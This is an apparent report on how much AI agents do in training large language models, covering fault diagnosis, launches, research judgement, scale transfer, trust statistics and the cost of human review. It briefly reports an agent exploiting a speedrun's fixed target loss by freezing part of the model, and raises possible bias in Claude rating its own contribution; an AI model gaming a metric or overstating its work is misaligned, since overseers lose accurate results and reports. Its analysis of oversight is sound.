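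Some faults are too small for a person to notice. A job that AMD restored from a checkpoint ran 1% slower than an identical job that started fresh. The GPUs, network and disks looked the same in both. The agent eventually found that each machine in the restored job had about 35 threads (strands of a program) ready to run, compared with 18 in the fresh one. It traced the extra threads to the restore procedure, which started them and never shut them down. Two patches reduced the gap to 0.15%. In a sixty-day run, a 1% slowdown would waste more than 14 hours of the cluster's time.

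The evidence is weaker in a case where the agent blamed the model itself. A job began to slow down around step 450, though all hardware measurements looked normal. The model was a mixture of experts, in which a router sends each token to a few specialised parts of the network. The agent found that a penalty for using these parts unevenly had spiked at the step where the slowdown began. It concluded that the router had switched to a pattern that needed more communication between machines. This is plausible, but Huang and Gu support it only by showing that the two changes happened at the same time. They don't report a rerun with a different penalty, which would have tested the explanation.

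All the published cases are successes, and Huang and Gu give no overall success rate. AMD also has an interest in making its GPUs look easy to use. Huang and Gu acknowledge that several cases took repeated analysis and correction, that missing measurements can leave the agent without an answer, and that simultaneous faults can mislead it. They advise operators to check the agent's recommendations independently before taking any high-impact action.

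Simultaneous faults are a particular concern for large runs. The job with the slow network used 192 GPUs, while Meta used up to 16,384 to train Llama 3. If each machine fails at the same rate, the larger job has faults about 85 times as often, so a new fault is much more likely to appear while the agent is still investigating the last one.

### Launching

Agents already launch small training jobs, sometimes without asking a person each time. In March 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released a simple public example called autoresearch, which gives an agent a small language-model training program on a single GPU. The agent edits the program, trains a model for five minutes and checks how well the model predicts text it has not seen. It keeps the edit if the result improved, discards it if not, and then tries another. An agent can make almost a hundred attempts this way in eight hours.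 Hugging Face, which hosts open models and datasets, offers an agent called ml-intern that covers more of the process, from reading papers and finding data to writing a training script and starting the job.

These tools work because a failed attempt wastes little GPU time. If Meta kept all 16,384 GPUs busy for the 54 days of the Llama 3 run that it described, it used roughly 250 million times as much GPU time as one five-minute attempt.

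Anthropic uses a similar loop to test each new model. It gives Claude code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and repeats. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up. In a separate safety research project, agents designed and ran their own experiments for a total of 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing. In both cases the agents did substantial work on their own, but a person had chosen the goal and how to score it, and no single job was very expensive.

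Launching inside a company's own systems seems to be harder. Agents working on their own succeed at 35% of training-run launches, according to OpenAI's November figure. Globaia, a website that charts developments in AI, reports a more favourable rating from Epoch AI, which puts launching runs at level 4, where AI leads the work.

Epoch AI's rating and OpenAI's 35% can both be right. Level 4 still includes a supervising person, so an agent could do most of the work on most launches and still fail often without help. OpenAI's researchers may also give agents harder launches than the typical one Epoch AI had in mind. However, Epoch AI calls its ratings best guesses, while OpenAI tried to measure outcomes. The 35% is also more relevant to whether an agent can launch a run unsupervised.

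Agents also write the code that training runs execute. Anthropic says that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. It doesn't give a separate figure for training code, but a person at Anthropic who approves a large run is probably approving a good deal of code that no person wrote. An automated Claude reviewer reads proposed changes before they can merge. Anthropic tested this reviewer on old changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. A bug in a large run may be harder to spot than one that takes down a website.

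### Deciding

People still make most of the decisions about what to train. According to Globaia, Epoch AI gives level 1, meaning marginal help, to choosing what to work on, deciding what to release and allocating computing power, and it rates no task at level 5. Epoch AI intends the ratings to describe how companies usually work, so a low rating doesn't show that agents can't do more.

Planning makes up a minimal share of what OpenAI's agents write, which supports the same conclusion. The agents must still be doing more planning than they did in January, because their output grew in every category. Planning's share is small because coding, technical help and monitoring make up so much of the growing total.

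Anthropic similarly says that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remain in its ability to choose goals. In engineering, people now supply the goal and often leave the method to Claude, including many smaller decisions such as which setting to test next or which result to follow up. For example, the engineer who handed over the crashing jobs decided that they needed fixing, and Claude made most of the choices after that.

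The best outside evidence comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. From August to October 2026, METR studied Anthropic using internal data, test scores of unreleased models and interviews with staff. According to Globaia's summary of the 5 November assessment, METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of model training. Researchers did describe "signs of life". METR acknowledges that readers have to rely heavily on its judgement, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

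### How much work agents do overall

The companies' most quoted figures cover all of their AI research, not just training runs. OpenAI reports that by mid-August 2026 its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. It counts eight hours of agent runtime as one agent-workday, so agents ran for about 25 hours per human workday, roughly equivalent to one agent per person running around the clock. Before June, total agent runtime was lower than total human labour.

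Runtime is a poor measure of how much agents achieve. An agent that watches a healthy run all night may add more than a workday to the total, while one that finds a serious bug in ten minutes adds almost nothing. Use also varies a lot between people. The median user in the research organisation used more than $600 of computing per day at OpenAI's customer prices, and the user at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. OpenAI counts everyone in the organisation as a researcher, including managers and people who build infrastructure, and its figures cover most but not all agent use.

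Agents also need a fair amount of help, since people intervened in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. In that figure, a task that needed one short hint counts the same as one a researcher had to rescue several times. The figure also excludes tasks that failed despite help, so it doesn't measure how often help was enough.

In September 2026, Anthropic published its R&D Automation Index, which uses Epoch AI's scale to estimate how much of each task in the company's own work AI does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "leads" 26% of this work (level 4) as of August, up from less than 1% in February. Globaia lists the monthly shares from March to August as 1%, 3%, 12%, 14%, 22% and 26%. More than 90% of the work was at level 3, "collaborates", or level 4. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next*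 reports that Claude was not fully autonomous in any part of the work that Anthropic measured.

To produce these numbers, Anthropic divided the work of making its models into 378 kinds of task. Each month, Claude rated its own contribution to each kind, using internal records such as Slack messages. Because these self-ratings could be biased, Anthropic compared them with ratings by staff. Globaia reports that Claude and staff gave the same rating 59% of the time and were within one level of each other 97% of the time. Two members of staff who rated the same task gave the same rating only 35% of the time.

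This is some reassurance that Claude doesn't wildly exaggerate its role, but it also shows how uncertain the scale is. Errors of one level matter because the 26% depends on where raters draw the line between "collaborates" and "leads". Suppose 64% of the work truly belonged at "collaborates" and 26% at "leads", and raters put a tenth of each on the wrong side of the line. They would move 6.4 points up and 2.6 points down, and report that Claude led about 30% of the work. The rise from 1% to 26% is much too large to come from such errors alone, unless the raters' standards also changed. But a difference of a few points between months could easily be noise.

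Anthropic also polled 130 people on its research teams in March 2026. The median respondent estimated that they produced around four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI, though Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower. METR (2026) criticised the sample size, wording and coarse questions of an earlier Anthropic survey on how staff used its models, and concluded that the results provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. METR's earlier research had also found that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to questions like these.

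### The largest pre-training runs

None of these totals shows what agents do on the largest pre-training runs. A company makes few decisions about such runs compared with the thousands of smaller choices in its daily research, so Anthropic's index could rise a long way while people still made every important decision about pre-training. The index could also stay the same if agents took over overnight monitoring of the biggest run. About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform in August, but the company hasn't said how many of them, if any, were monitoring a large run.

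OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish which changes an agent may make to a large pre-training run without asking, or how many people are on call while it runs. They also don't report how many problems agents missed, how many false alarms they raised, or how often people rejected their proposed fixes. Without these details, readers can't tell whether Codex helped GPT-5.3-Codex's training run recover from a serious failure or mostly produced useful graphs.

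The companies have commercial reasons for keeping some of this private. OpenAI says it has to balance transparency against protecting security and proprietary information, and Anthropic told METR that the evidence it redacted could speed up other developers. But much of the missing information would reveal little about how to build a better model. Meta's engineers kept a logbook of what they did when the OPT-175B run went wrong. Readers could answer most of these questions from a similar log of a current run that marked which actions an agent proposed, which it took itself and which a person reversed.

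## How good is agents' research judgement, and does it carry over to large runs?

Research judgement covers choosing which experiment to run, telling a real result from a fluke, and recognising when an approach has failed. Anyone who decides what goes into a large training run relies on it constantly. No company has published a record of agents making such decisions on its largest runs, so the evidence comes from small experiments. In these, agents do well when they have a number to improve and a quick way to measure it, but much worse when they have to work out for themselves what would answer the question.

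### Improving a number

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model (124 million parameters) as quickly as possible. Every entry must run on eight GPUs and reach a loss of 3.28 on text the model has not seen, but contestants may change almost anything else about the training program. Between May 2024 and April 2026, they cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two.

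In July 2026 METR used this contest to introduce a measure that it calls the expenditure horizon. Agents tend to find the easy improvements fast and then run dry, while people make slower but steadier progress. If $g_A(x)$ is the improvement that an agent achieves with a budget of $x$ dollars, and $g_H(x)$ is what people achieve with the same budget, the expenditure horizon is the budget $x^*$ at which

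$$g_A(x^*) = g_H(x^*).$$

An agent is a better buy than people below this budget and a worse one above it. The agent's budget has to cover GPU time for its experiments as well as the cost of running the model.

METR estimated the human effort partly from interviews with two prolific contestants, who recalled spending about 140 hours on six records that together cut training time by 9.8%. It also had a language model estimate the effort behind every record, then scaled those estimates up because they were lower than the contestants' recollections. METR settled on about 16 hours of work per 1% gain, or $2,400 at $150 an hour, which it rounded to $2,500.

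It then ran six models, one run each, with up to $10,000 per run over about five days. All of them started from the contest's 78th record, a program that trained the model in about 86 seconds. Training times and losses vary by chance, so METR re-ran every reported improvement more than 40 times. The apparent gains of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise, so their expenditure horizon was zero. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. GPT-5.5 made training about 1% faster, for a horizon of $2,300, and Opus 4.8 about 1.5% faster, for a horizon of $3,300. At METR's human rate, $10,000 would have bought a gain of about 4%.

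An agent that picks the best of many results can easily mistake noise for progress. If it tries 100 equally good variants and keeps the one with the best score, that score will on average be 2.5 standard deviations better than the true value. The agent can expose the mistake by re-running the winner, which is easy when a run takes a minute and a half.

The contest's maintainer reviewed the two strongest agents' changes and would have accepted about 70% of the ideas, but those ideas produced only about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and 50% of GPT-5.5's. One rejected trick froze part of the model once the loss was within about 0.001 of the target. This helps a model reach a fixed loss sooner, but a real pre-training run has no fixed target loss. The maintainer described most of the remaining changes as "fiddling with knobs" and thought they would be less useful for other models. GPT-5.5's best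 idea, by contrast, came from examining the timings in its own logs. It found that loading the data was slow and rewrote that part of the program.

The dollar figures are uncertain. If a 1% gain costs people $1,000 instead of $2,500, Opus 4.8's horizon falls to $120, and if it costs $10,000, the horizon rises to $14,400. The agents also used GPUs wastefully, and experiments made up 70% to 90% of most runs' cost. METR doubts that cheaper experiments would change the horizon dramatically, because the agents had mostly stopped finding improvements. *RE-Bench* found a similar pattern in 2024, when Wijk, Lin and colleagues gave seven research engineering problems to agents and to 61 human experts. The best agents scored four times as high as the experts when both had two hours, slightly lower at eight hours, and half as high at 32 hours.

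Newer models go further than the ones METR tested. The AI company Prime Intellect runs agents on a related contest that counts training steps instead of seconds and allows changes mainly to the optimizer and its settings. Its *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports that in May two agents beat the human record of 2,990 steps, with Opus 4.7 reaching 2,930. The company's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes a later, larger test of 18 models, with 153 runs lasting up to eight days each. Its *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* reports that Opus 4.8 got down to 3,018 steps, Opus 5 to 2,920 and Fable 5 to 2,726.

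These are real improvements, but the method depends on trials that each use little compute. The two agents in May carried out about 10,000 training runs, using 14,000 GPU-hours, to save 2% of the steps.

In Anthropic's test of speeding up training code, Mythos Preview reached about 52 times the original speed, a far bigger number than METR's 1.5%. The starting code explains much of the difference. METR's agents began with a program that contestants had already improved 77 times, while Anthropic's code evidently left a lot of room for improvement. Anthropic warns against reading the 52 as a speed-up of real training and puts more weight on the comparison between models.

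### Fixing faults in a model's behaviour

Agents can also improve scores that don't measure speed. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents ten known faults to fix in small open models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts that disguise a harmful request). Five agents running Opus 4.8 worked on each fault. Each agent had up to 48 hours to read the literature, propose a training method, train the model for about 30 minutes on one H200 GPU, receive a score and try again.

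For comparison, 28 human researchers each spent up to eight hours devising methods for seven of the ten faults. All had worked on AI safety for at least a year and had published on at least one of the faults. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents overtook the human ideas after 6.4 hours on average. On deception, Anthropic's *automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score, compared with 20% for the human researchers.

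The contest was uneven, though, because the researchers submitted their ideas without seeing any results, while the agents kept the best of roughly 150 scored methods. Picking the top score also inflated the agents' figure a little by chance. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and don't treat this as a direct comparison. The experiment does show that an agent with a fast and reliable score can find good methods for about $4 an hour in model costs, compared with $150 an hour for the researchers' time.

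A fairer comparison in the same project tested whether human guidance helped. Thirty runs started from a researcher's idea and thirty from the agents' own, and the two groups ended up with similar scores. If an agent can test 150 methods, a poor first idea matters little, because the agent soon sees low scores and tries something else. An earlier experiment suggests that guidance does help. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine agents look for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements. The agents improved faster and got further when each started with a different assigned research direction. Without assigned directions, they soon settled on a few similar approaches.

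### Questions without a score

Much of the research that leads up to a large run has no score to optimize. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on this kind of research in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, using a method they call shadow evaluation. They gave an agent the central question of a research paper that was not yet public, then asked the paper's authors to grade the result as they would a conference submission. The agent could not look up the answer, and the graders had spent months on the same question.

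They did this with two papers. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about how to detect when the data given to a model that makes predictions from tables no longer resemble the data it was built for. In each case Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for its running costs, and separate credits for GPUs. The authors scored its papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

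The agents handled the engineering fine. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and repaired GPU machines that kept crashing, and their first hypotheses resembled the authors' own early ideas. They ran into trouble when those ideas didn't work straight away. On the question about tables, the agent tried six approaches, mostly on artificial data, and dropped all of them within fourteen hours. It had 110 hours left, but instead of starting again it wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, who graded it, called this "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts. On the question about personas, the agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five.

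Both agents also sent their drafts to AI reviewing tools, which raised many of the objections that the human graders later made. The reviews mixed fundamental objections with minor ones, and the agents responded to both in much the same way, by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They never changed their approach. An agent watching a large run could similarly report a fatal problem accurately but list it among twenty small ones without marking it as more serious.

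The agents also managed their resources poorly. Both finished having spent less than half their budget for running the model, even though their own reviews still recommended rejection. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the question about tables with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software, the agent made the opposite mistake. It spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, leaving almost nothing to scale up its best candidate.

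There are good reasons not to rely too heavily on two papers. The graders knew that a machine had written them and may have preferred their own way of answering the question. The agents had to submit a paper and could not report that they had found nothing. Some members of the team disclose that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without human help. But the AI reviewers raised similar objections, and a different model failed in similar ways. More time would probably not have helped, since the agents left so much of their budget unused.

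*Athanor* (2026) describes some of the same habits in a task that did have a score. A team of agents took a raw base model, fresh from pre-training, and trained it to match the version the vendor had released for users, which is a substantial achievement. Records of 500 jobs from the project show that the agents recombined known methods and settled early on one recipe. They checked the form of their training data but rarely whether the data were correct. They still succeeded because these habits did not lower the score enough to prevent it.

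Anthropic has tried to measure judgement one decision at a time. It collected 129 moments from real research sessions in which a person had chosen a direction that turned out to be a detour, for instance while investigating why a training run kept crashing. It gave various models the work up to that moment and had each propose a next step. A separate copy of Claude, which was also given the rest of the session, then judged whether the model's or the person's choice was better. Proposals from Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, were judged better 51% of the time, and those from Mythos Preview, in April 2026, 64% of the time.

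Because Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the person had chosen badly, 64% doesn't mean that the model is usually the better judge. On another 127 moments, where the person's next step had been strong, the models won only about 20% of the time. The two results can be combined. If a fraction $q$ of a researcher's choices are detours, the model's overall rate of winning is

$$0.64\,q + 0.20\,(1-q),$$

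which exceeds one half only when $q$ is above 0.68. The model would be the better guide for a researcher who went wrong more than two times in three. This assumes that 20% holds for Mythos Preview in particular, which Anthropic doesn't say. The improvement from 51% to 64% is also fairly uncertain with 129 cases, since each figure has a margin of error of about eight or nine percentage points.

Good advice is still useful when work goes wrong, and a person can ask for it and still make the decision. An agent acting alone would face the harder problem of recognising when to change direction. Anthropic's test doesn't measure that ability, because people had already identified those moments.

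The length of the feedback loop explains much of the disagreement between these tests. In the speedrun an agent learns within two minutes whether an idea worked, and in Chen and colleagues' experiment it learns soon after half an hour of training. An agent can then succeed despite bad judgement, because trial and error will correct it. In the shadow evaluations the agents had only their own reading of ambiguous evidence to correct their choices. Large pre-training runs show the loss continuously, but it may take months to learn what matters most, which is whether the change was worth making.

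### Why a change can help a small model and hurt a large one

Companies get around this delay by testing changes on small models first. An agent that is good at improving small models would be nearly as useful for large runs if the improvements carried over. They often do, but they can shrink or reverse in several ways.

The right training settings depend on the size of the model. If a layer becomes ten times as wide, each of its outputs adds up ten times as many terms, so the same small change to every weight can move the output ten times as far. A learning rate that suited the narrow layer may be much too high for the wide one. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026) lists other differences between small and large runs. Larger models may have different amounts of noise in their gradients, larger datasets change how much the early and late parts of training matter, and running on more machines changes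 how long it takes to move data between them. Number formats can matter too, as they did for Argonne's 80-billion-parameter model.

Another is that an improvement may fade with scale. Suppose that the part of the loss that training can still remove falls as a power of the computing $C$, measured in multiples of the small test. The existing method leaves $C^{-0.050}$, and a proposed change leaves $0.98\,C^{-0.047}$. In the small test, where $C=1$, the change is 2% better. The ratio between the two is

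$$\frac{0.98\,C^{-0.047}}{C^{-0.050}} = 0.98\,C^{0.003},$$

which reaches 1 when $C$ is about 840. At 3,800 times the computing of the test, which was the distance between Meta's biggest test for Llama 3 and the real run, the change makes the result about 0.5% worse.

These invented numbers illustrate the kind of trend a team would need to look for. The advantage shrinks from 2% to 1.3% with ten times the original computing power, and to 0.6% with a hundred times. Someone who ran all three tests could see the trend if chance variation was no more than a few tenths of a per cent. An agent that ran only the smallest test a hundred times would become more and more certain of a result that doesn't hold for the large run.

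Even specialists find it hard to establish which optimizers train large models faster. Many papers have claimed that some alternative is much faster than AdamW, the standard choice. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) compares eleven optimizers and concludes that many of these gains appeared because AdamW was poorly tuned. With fair tuning, the best alternatives gave only a modest speed-up, which fell to 1.1 times for a model with 1.2 billion parameters. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) similarly finds that one family of optimizers can beat AdamW with large batches, but loses this advantage as models grow.

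Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*. They worked out how two training settings, the learning rate and weight decay, should change as a model gets wider and deeper. With these rules, three other optimizers stayed close to 1.4 times as fast as AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. With the wrong rules, the gain quickly vanished. Some gains that seemed to fade with scale may therefore have been real, and faded because the settings were scaled badly. On a sixty-day run, a 1.4-fold speed-up would save about 17 days and a 1.1-fold speed-up about five. However, neither paper goes beyond 1.4 billion parameters, and the largest Llama 3 model has about 290 times as many.

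Very small models are unusually sensitive to their settings, and *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites earlier work that found predictions from models with 100 million parameters or fewer to be unreliable. The speedrun's model, with 124 million parameters, is only just above that range. The paper recommends exploring the settings thoroughly at small scale, where this is feasible, and then using simple rules to scale them up. It advises more caution about extrapolating the exact loss, because small errors compound.

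### Do agents notice when the scale changes?

A careful researcher retests old conclusions when conditions change. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes an agent that did not. The agent first tuned an image classifier with 5.8 million parameters on CIFAR-10, a dataset with ten kinds of object. When it moved to a model with 22 million parameters and to CIFAR-100, which has a hundred kinds, it reused its earlier settings without comment.

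Several of the agent's conclusions from the small task turned out to be wrong on the larger one. On the small task, the agent had gained 0.68 percentage points of accuracy by switching off mixup, a technique that trains on blends of two images. On the larger task, switching mixup back on gained 0.77 points. The effect of label smoothing, which discourages overconfident answers, reversed in the same way. The agent rechecked its conclusions only after a person prompted it to.

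The number of categories changed as well as the size of the model, and may explain the reversals better than size does. This hardly excuses the agent, since a large run also differs from its tests in several ways at once. The paper suggests recording with each finding the conditions in which it held, and retesting the most important findings whenever those conditions change. Software could enforce this rule even if the agent had no judgement.

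Anthropic's experiments give mixed evidence on whether agents' ideas carry over to other settings. In an experiment whose strong model had 4 billion parameters, Wen and colleagues' agents recovered 97% of the performance gap between a weak supervisor and ideal training. Two of the human authors recovered 23% after spending seven days tuning existing methods. The team then tried one of the agents' best ideas on Claude Sonnet 4, using the company's production systems, and gained half a percentage point, which was within the noise. They suspect they set the method up badly. They also observe that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the data and models on which the agents found them.

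The methods for fixing faults in behaviour did better, and still worked on models between 1.8 and 4.7 times as large. In a further test by Chen and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5 chose training data to fix all ten faults at once in an early version of Opus 4.8, a somewhat more capable model. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet 5 had used about 2,400 training examples to bring the early version to 65% on an automated audit of its behaviour. The released Opus 4.8 scored 72%.

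This is the best evidence here that agents' research can work on a full-sized commercial model. But it concerns a late stage of training that takes little compute, so an agent could try 50 versions on the actual model and didn't need to extrapolate. An agent couldn't do that in pre-training. A factor of 4.7 in model size is also much smaller than the factor of 25 between Meta's largest test model and the largest Llama 3.

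### Why not simply check at full size?

Meta described 54 days of Llama 3 training, which would cost about $42 million at an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour. Testing a change on the real model for a tenth of that time would cost about $4 million, and the team would also need a matching stretch of training without the change for comparison. According to METR's study, accurately measuring a new pre-training method on a leading model may require spending millions of dollars first.

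A shorter check would use less compute but might mislead. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* reports that the ranking of optimizers often changes during training, so the best one after a tenth of the run may not be the best at the end. For example, a learning rate that is slightly too high can lower the loss faster at first but leave it higher later.

It would also have to measure more than one thing. The speedrun's target is a single loss, but a company wants its large model to write code, answer questions in many languages, follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. A change may improve some of these and damage others. Chen and colleagues dealt with this by scoring each method on several benchmarks. If a model starts at $s_0$ on a benchmark where a perfect score is 1, and reaches $s_1$ after training, the method has closed the fraction

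$$c = \frac{s_1 - s_0}{1 - s_0}$$

of the gap. They combined the fractions from $k$ benchmarks into a geometric mean, $(c_1 c_2 \cdots c_k)^{1/k}$. A method that closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and nothing on a third has an ordinary average of 53%, but its geometric mean is zero. An agent therefore can't win by doing very well on the easy benchmarks and ignoring the rest.

The formula protects only what it includes. To guard the model's general abilities, the team rejected any method that clearly lowered its results in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. Each test had only 200 to 300 questions, so chance variation was large, and a drop counted only if it exceeded roughly 11 to 13 percentage points. All ten winning methods passed, although scores for following instructions fell with every one of them, in five cases by between 9.5 and 12 points. Any one of these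 drops could have been chance, but chance is a much less likely explanation for all ten.

Stricter tests are possible, but they need many more questions. The margin of error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so catching a drop of 3 points instead of 12 takes about sixteen times as many. Adding more tests also brings more false alarms. If 20 independent tests each give a false alarm 5% of the time, a harmless change will set off at least one of them 64% of the time. Someone then has to decide which alarms matter, and how much loss in one ability to accept for a gain in another. An agent can optimise for that trade-off once people have settled it, but settling it is part of deciding what the model is for.

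### How long a record would an agent need?

A company could assess an agent by its results alone, without examining its judgement, but this is difficult because it takes many runs. If the agent has handled that many without a serious failure, perhaps it can be trusted with the next one.

Let $p$ be the chance that the agent causes a serious failure in any one run, and assume that runs are independent. The chance of $n$ runs in a row without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on $p$ is the failure rate at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

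$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The last step uses $-\ln 0.05 \approx 2.996$. The approximation is good for long records but too pessimistic for very short ones, so the table uses the exact formula.

| Runs without a failure | Failure rate that the record cannot rule out |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
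| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

An agent needs about 300 runs without a failure to show that its failure rate is below 1%. If it fails once, it needs more than 470 runs. A company that completed four large runs a year would need 75 years to reach 300. Even ten runs without a failure would be compatible with a failure rate of one in four.

Identifying a bad agent takes much less time. OpenAI's figure of 79% for monitoring implies a failure rate of 21%, although many of those failures may be minor. An agent that failed that often would have less than a 10% chance of completing ten attempts without a failure. A short trial can therefore rule out an agent, but only a very long one can show that an agent is safe to leave alone.

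Counting decisions instead of runs gives more evidence. Llama 3's training had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. If an agent handled all of them correctly, that single run would put an upper bound of about 0.7% on its error rate per interruption. But if the true rate were 0.7%, a second run with 419 interruptions would have a 95% chance of including at least one mistake. Decisions within a run are also less independent than separate runs, because one wrong belief about the cause of a fault can spoil a whole series of repairs.

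The more common reply is to pool evidence from the thousands of smaller runs that agents launch and watch. Much of it would be relevant, since a wrong file path or a misread log is the same mistake on eight GPUs as on eight thousand. The weakness is easiest to see by splitting the failure rate for large runs into two parts:

$$p_{\text{large}} = p_{\text{shared}} + p_{\text{scale}}.$$

The first part, $p_{\text{shared}}$, covers failures that are just as likely in small runs, and the second, $p_{\text{scale}}$, covers failures that appear only in large ones, such as Argonne's fault with saving checkpoints in the background. Ten thousand small runs without a failure would lower the upper bound on $p_{\text{shared}}$ to 0.03%. They would provide no evidence about $p_{\text{scale}}$, which the company could still estimate only from its handful of large runs.

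A company can partly close this gap. It could give agents progressively larger runs and look for new kinds of failure at each step, just as it would check whether an improvement fades with scale. It could also replay the records of past large runs, stop at difficult moments, and ask the agent what to do next, as Anthropic did with research sessions. Replays can show whether an agent spots a problem that people later confirmed. They work less well when the agent proposes something nobody tried, because no one knows how the run would have gone.

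People don't meet this standard either. No engineer has led 300 large training runs, yet companies let engineers lead them, so the 3/n rule can't be the only basis for trust. Companies also rely on engineers' explanations of their choices, on colleagues who would notice different mistakes, and on experience that stays with the same person from one run to the next. Agents have a harder time building up that experience because companies replace models so often. Between November 2025 and April 2026, Anthropic's best model went from Opus 4.5 to Mythos Preview. A company that began counting clean runs with one model might have counted one or two before it had to decide how much of that record should apply to the next model.

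## Does human control of a large run pay for itself?

Neither agents nor engineers can build a record of hundreds of large runs, so a company has to choose who controls the next one without proof that either is reliable. It can still compare the cost of a human check with the losses the check prevents. The strongest argument for checking is that a person's time is very cheap compared with the computer time it protects. Suppose a cluster has 100,000 GPUs worth $3 an hour each, and a researcher costs the company $500 an hour. An hour of the researcher's time costs as much as six seconds of the cluster's. A check that saves one day of training pays for 14,400 hours of the researcher's time, or about seven years of full-time work.

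By the same numbers, human control is expensive when the cluster sits idle until a person responds. Half an hour of waiting costs $150,000, regardless of the person's salary. Whether a check is worthwhile therefore depends less on salaries than on how long it delays the run and how much a mistake would waste.

### What a cluster costs

The $3 is roughly the current price of renting an H100, an older Nvidia GPU that is still in demand for training. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives $2.95 an hour for 28 November, and much higher prices for newer chips. At those prices, 100,000 GPUs would cost:

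| GPU | Price per GPU-hour | Cluster per hour | Cluster per day | Sixty-day run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | $2.95 | $295,000 | $7.1 million | $425 million |
| H200 | $6.88 | $688,000 | $16.5 million | $991 million |
| B200 | $9.52 | $952,000 | $22.8 million | $1.37 billion |
| B300 | $10.85 | $1,085,000 | $26.0 million | $1.56 billion |

The figures for the newer chips are rough, because EconoTimes doesn't name the index behind them and its H200 price rose 14.7% in one week. Newer chips also train faster, so a day on them costs more but gets more training done.

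Even the H100 has no single rental price. In mid-October, completed rentals averaged $2.74 an hour on one index, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* explains that companies rent most GPUs under private contracts of six months or more, and that posted prices often lag behind contract prices. The price of a one-year H100 contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. A broader measure, in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, was $6.62 in the second half of 2023 and $2.80 in March 2026.

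The companies that train the largest models often sign four- or five-year contracts for 24,000 to 48,000 GPUs or more. They probably pay less per hour than a customer who rents a few machines, so $3 may be too high for their H100s, though it is almost certainly too low for their newest chips.

A company with a five-year contract also pays the same whether its GPUs are training or idle. During a wait, it loses whatever the GPUs would otherwise have produced, and the rental price is only a proxy for that loss.

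### When a check pays

A check is worth making if

$$p\,c\,L \;>\; R + D\,V + W.$$

The left side is the loss that the check prevents on average:

- $p$ is the chance that the agent's decision is wrong.
- $c$ is the share of wrong decisions that the reviewers catch.
- $L$ is what an uncaught mistake costs the company, which leaves out any harm to people elsewhere.

The right side is what the check costs:

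- $R$ is the cost of the reviewers' time.
- $D$ is how long the cluster waits, and $V$ is the value of an hour of its time.
- $W$ is the average cost of the reviewers' own mistakes, when they overrule an agent that was right.

Suppose an agent plans a large run on the H100 cluster, which costs $300,000 an hour, or $7.2 million a day. Having ten people review the plan for two hours costs $10,000 at $500 an hour each, plus $600,000 if the cluster sits idle while they work. If there is a 5% chance that the plan contains a mistake that would waste ten days of training, the expected loss without review is 5% of $72 million, or $3.6 million. If the reviewers would catch half of such mistakes, the review saves $1.8 million on average and costs $610,000, including the idle time. The company gains about $1.2 million on average, before accounting for wrong overrides.

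The 5% and the one half are both guesses. The review breaks even if the agent makes such a mistake in 1.7% of launches when the cluster sits idle during the review, or in about one launch in 3,600 when the cluster has other work to do. Salaries hardly affect either conclusion. At the $150 an hour that METR assumed for human labour on the NanoGPT speedrun, the reviewers would cost $3,000 instead of $10,000.

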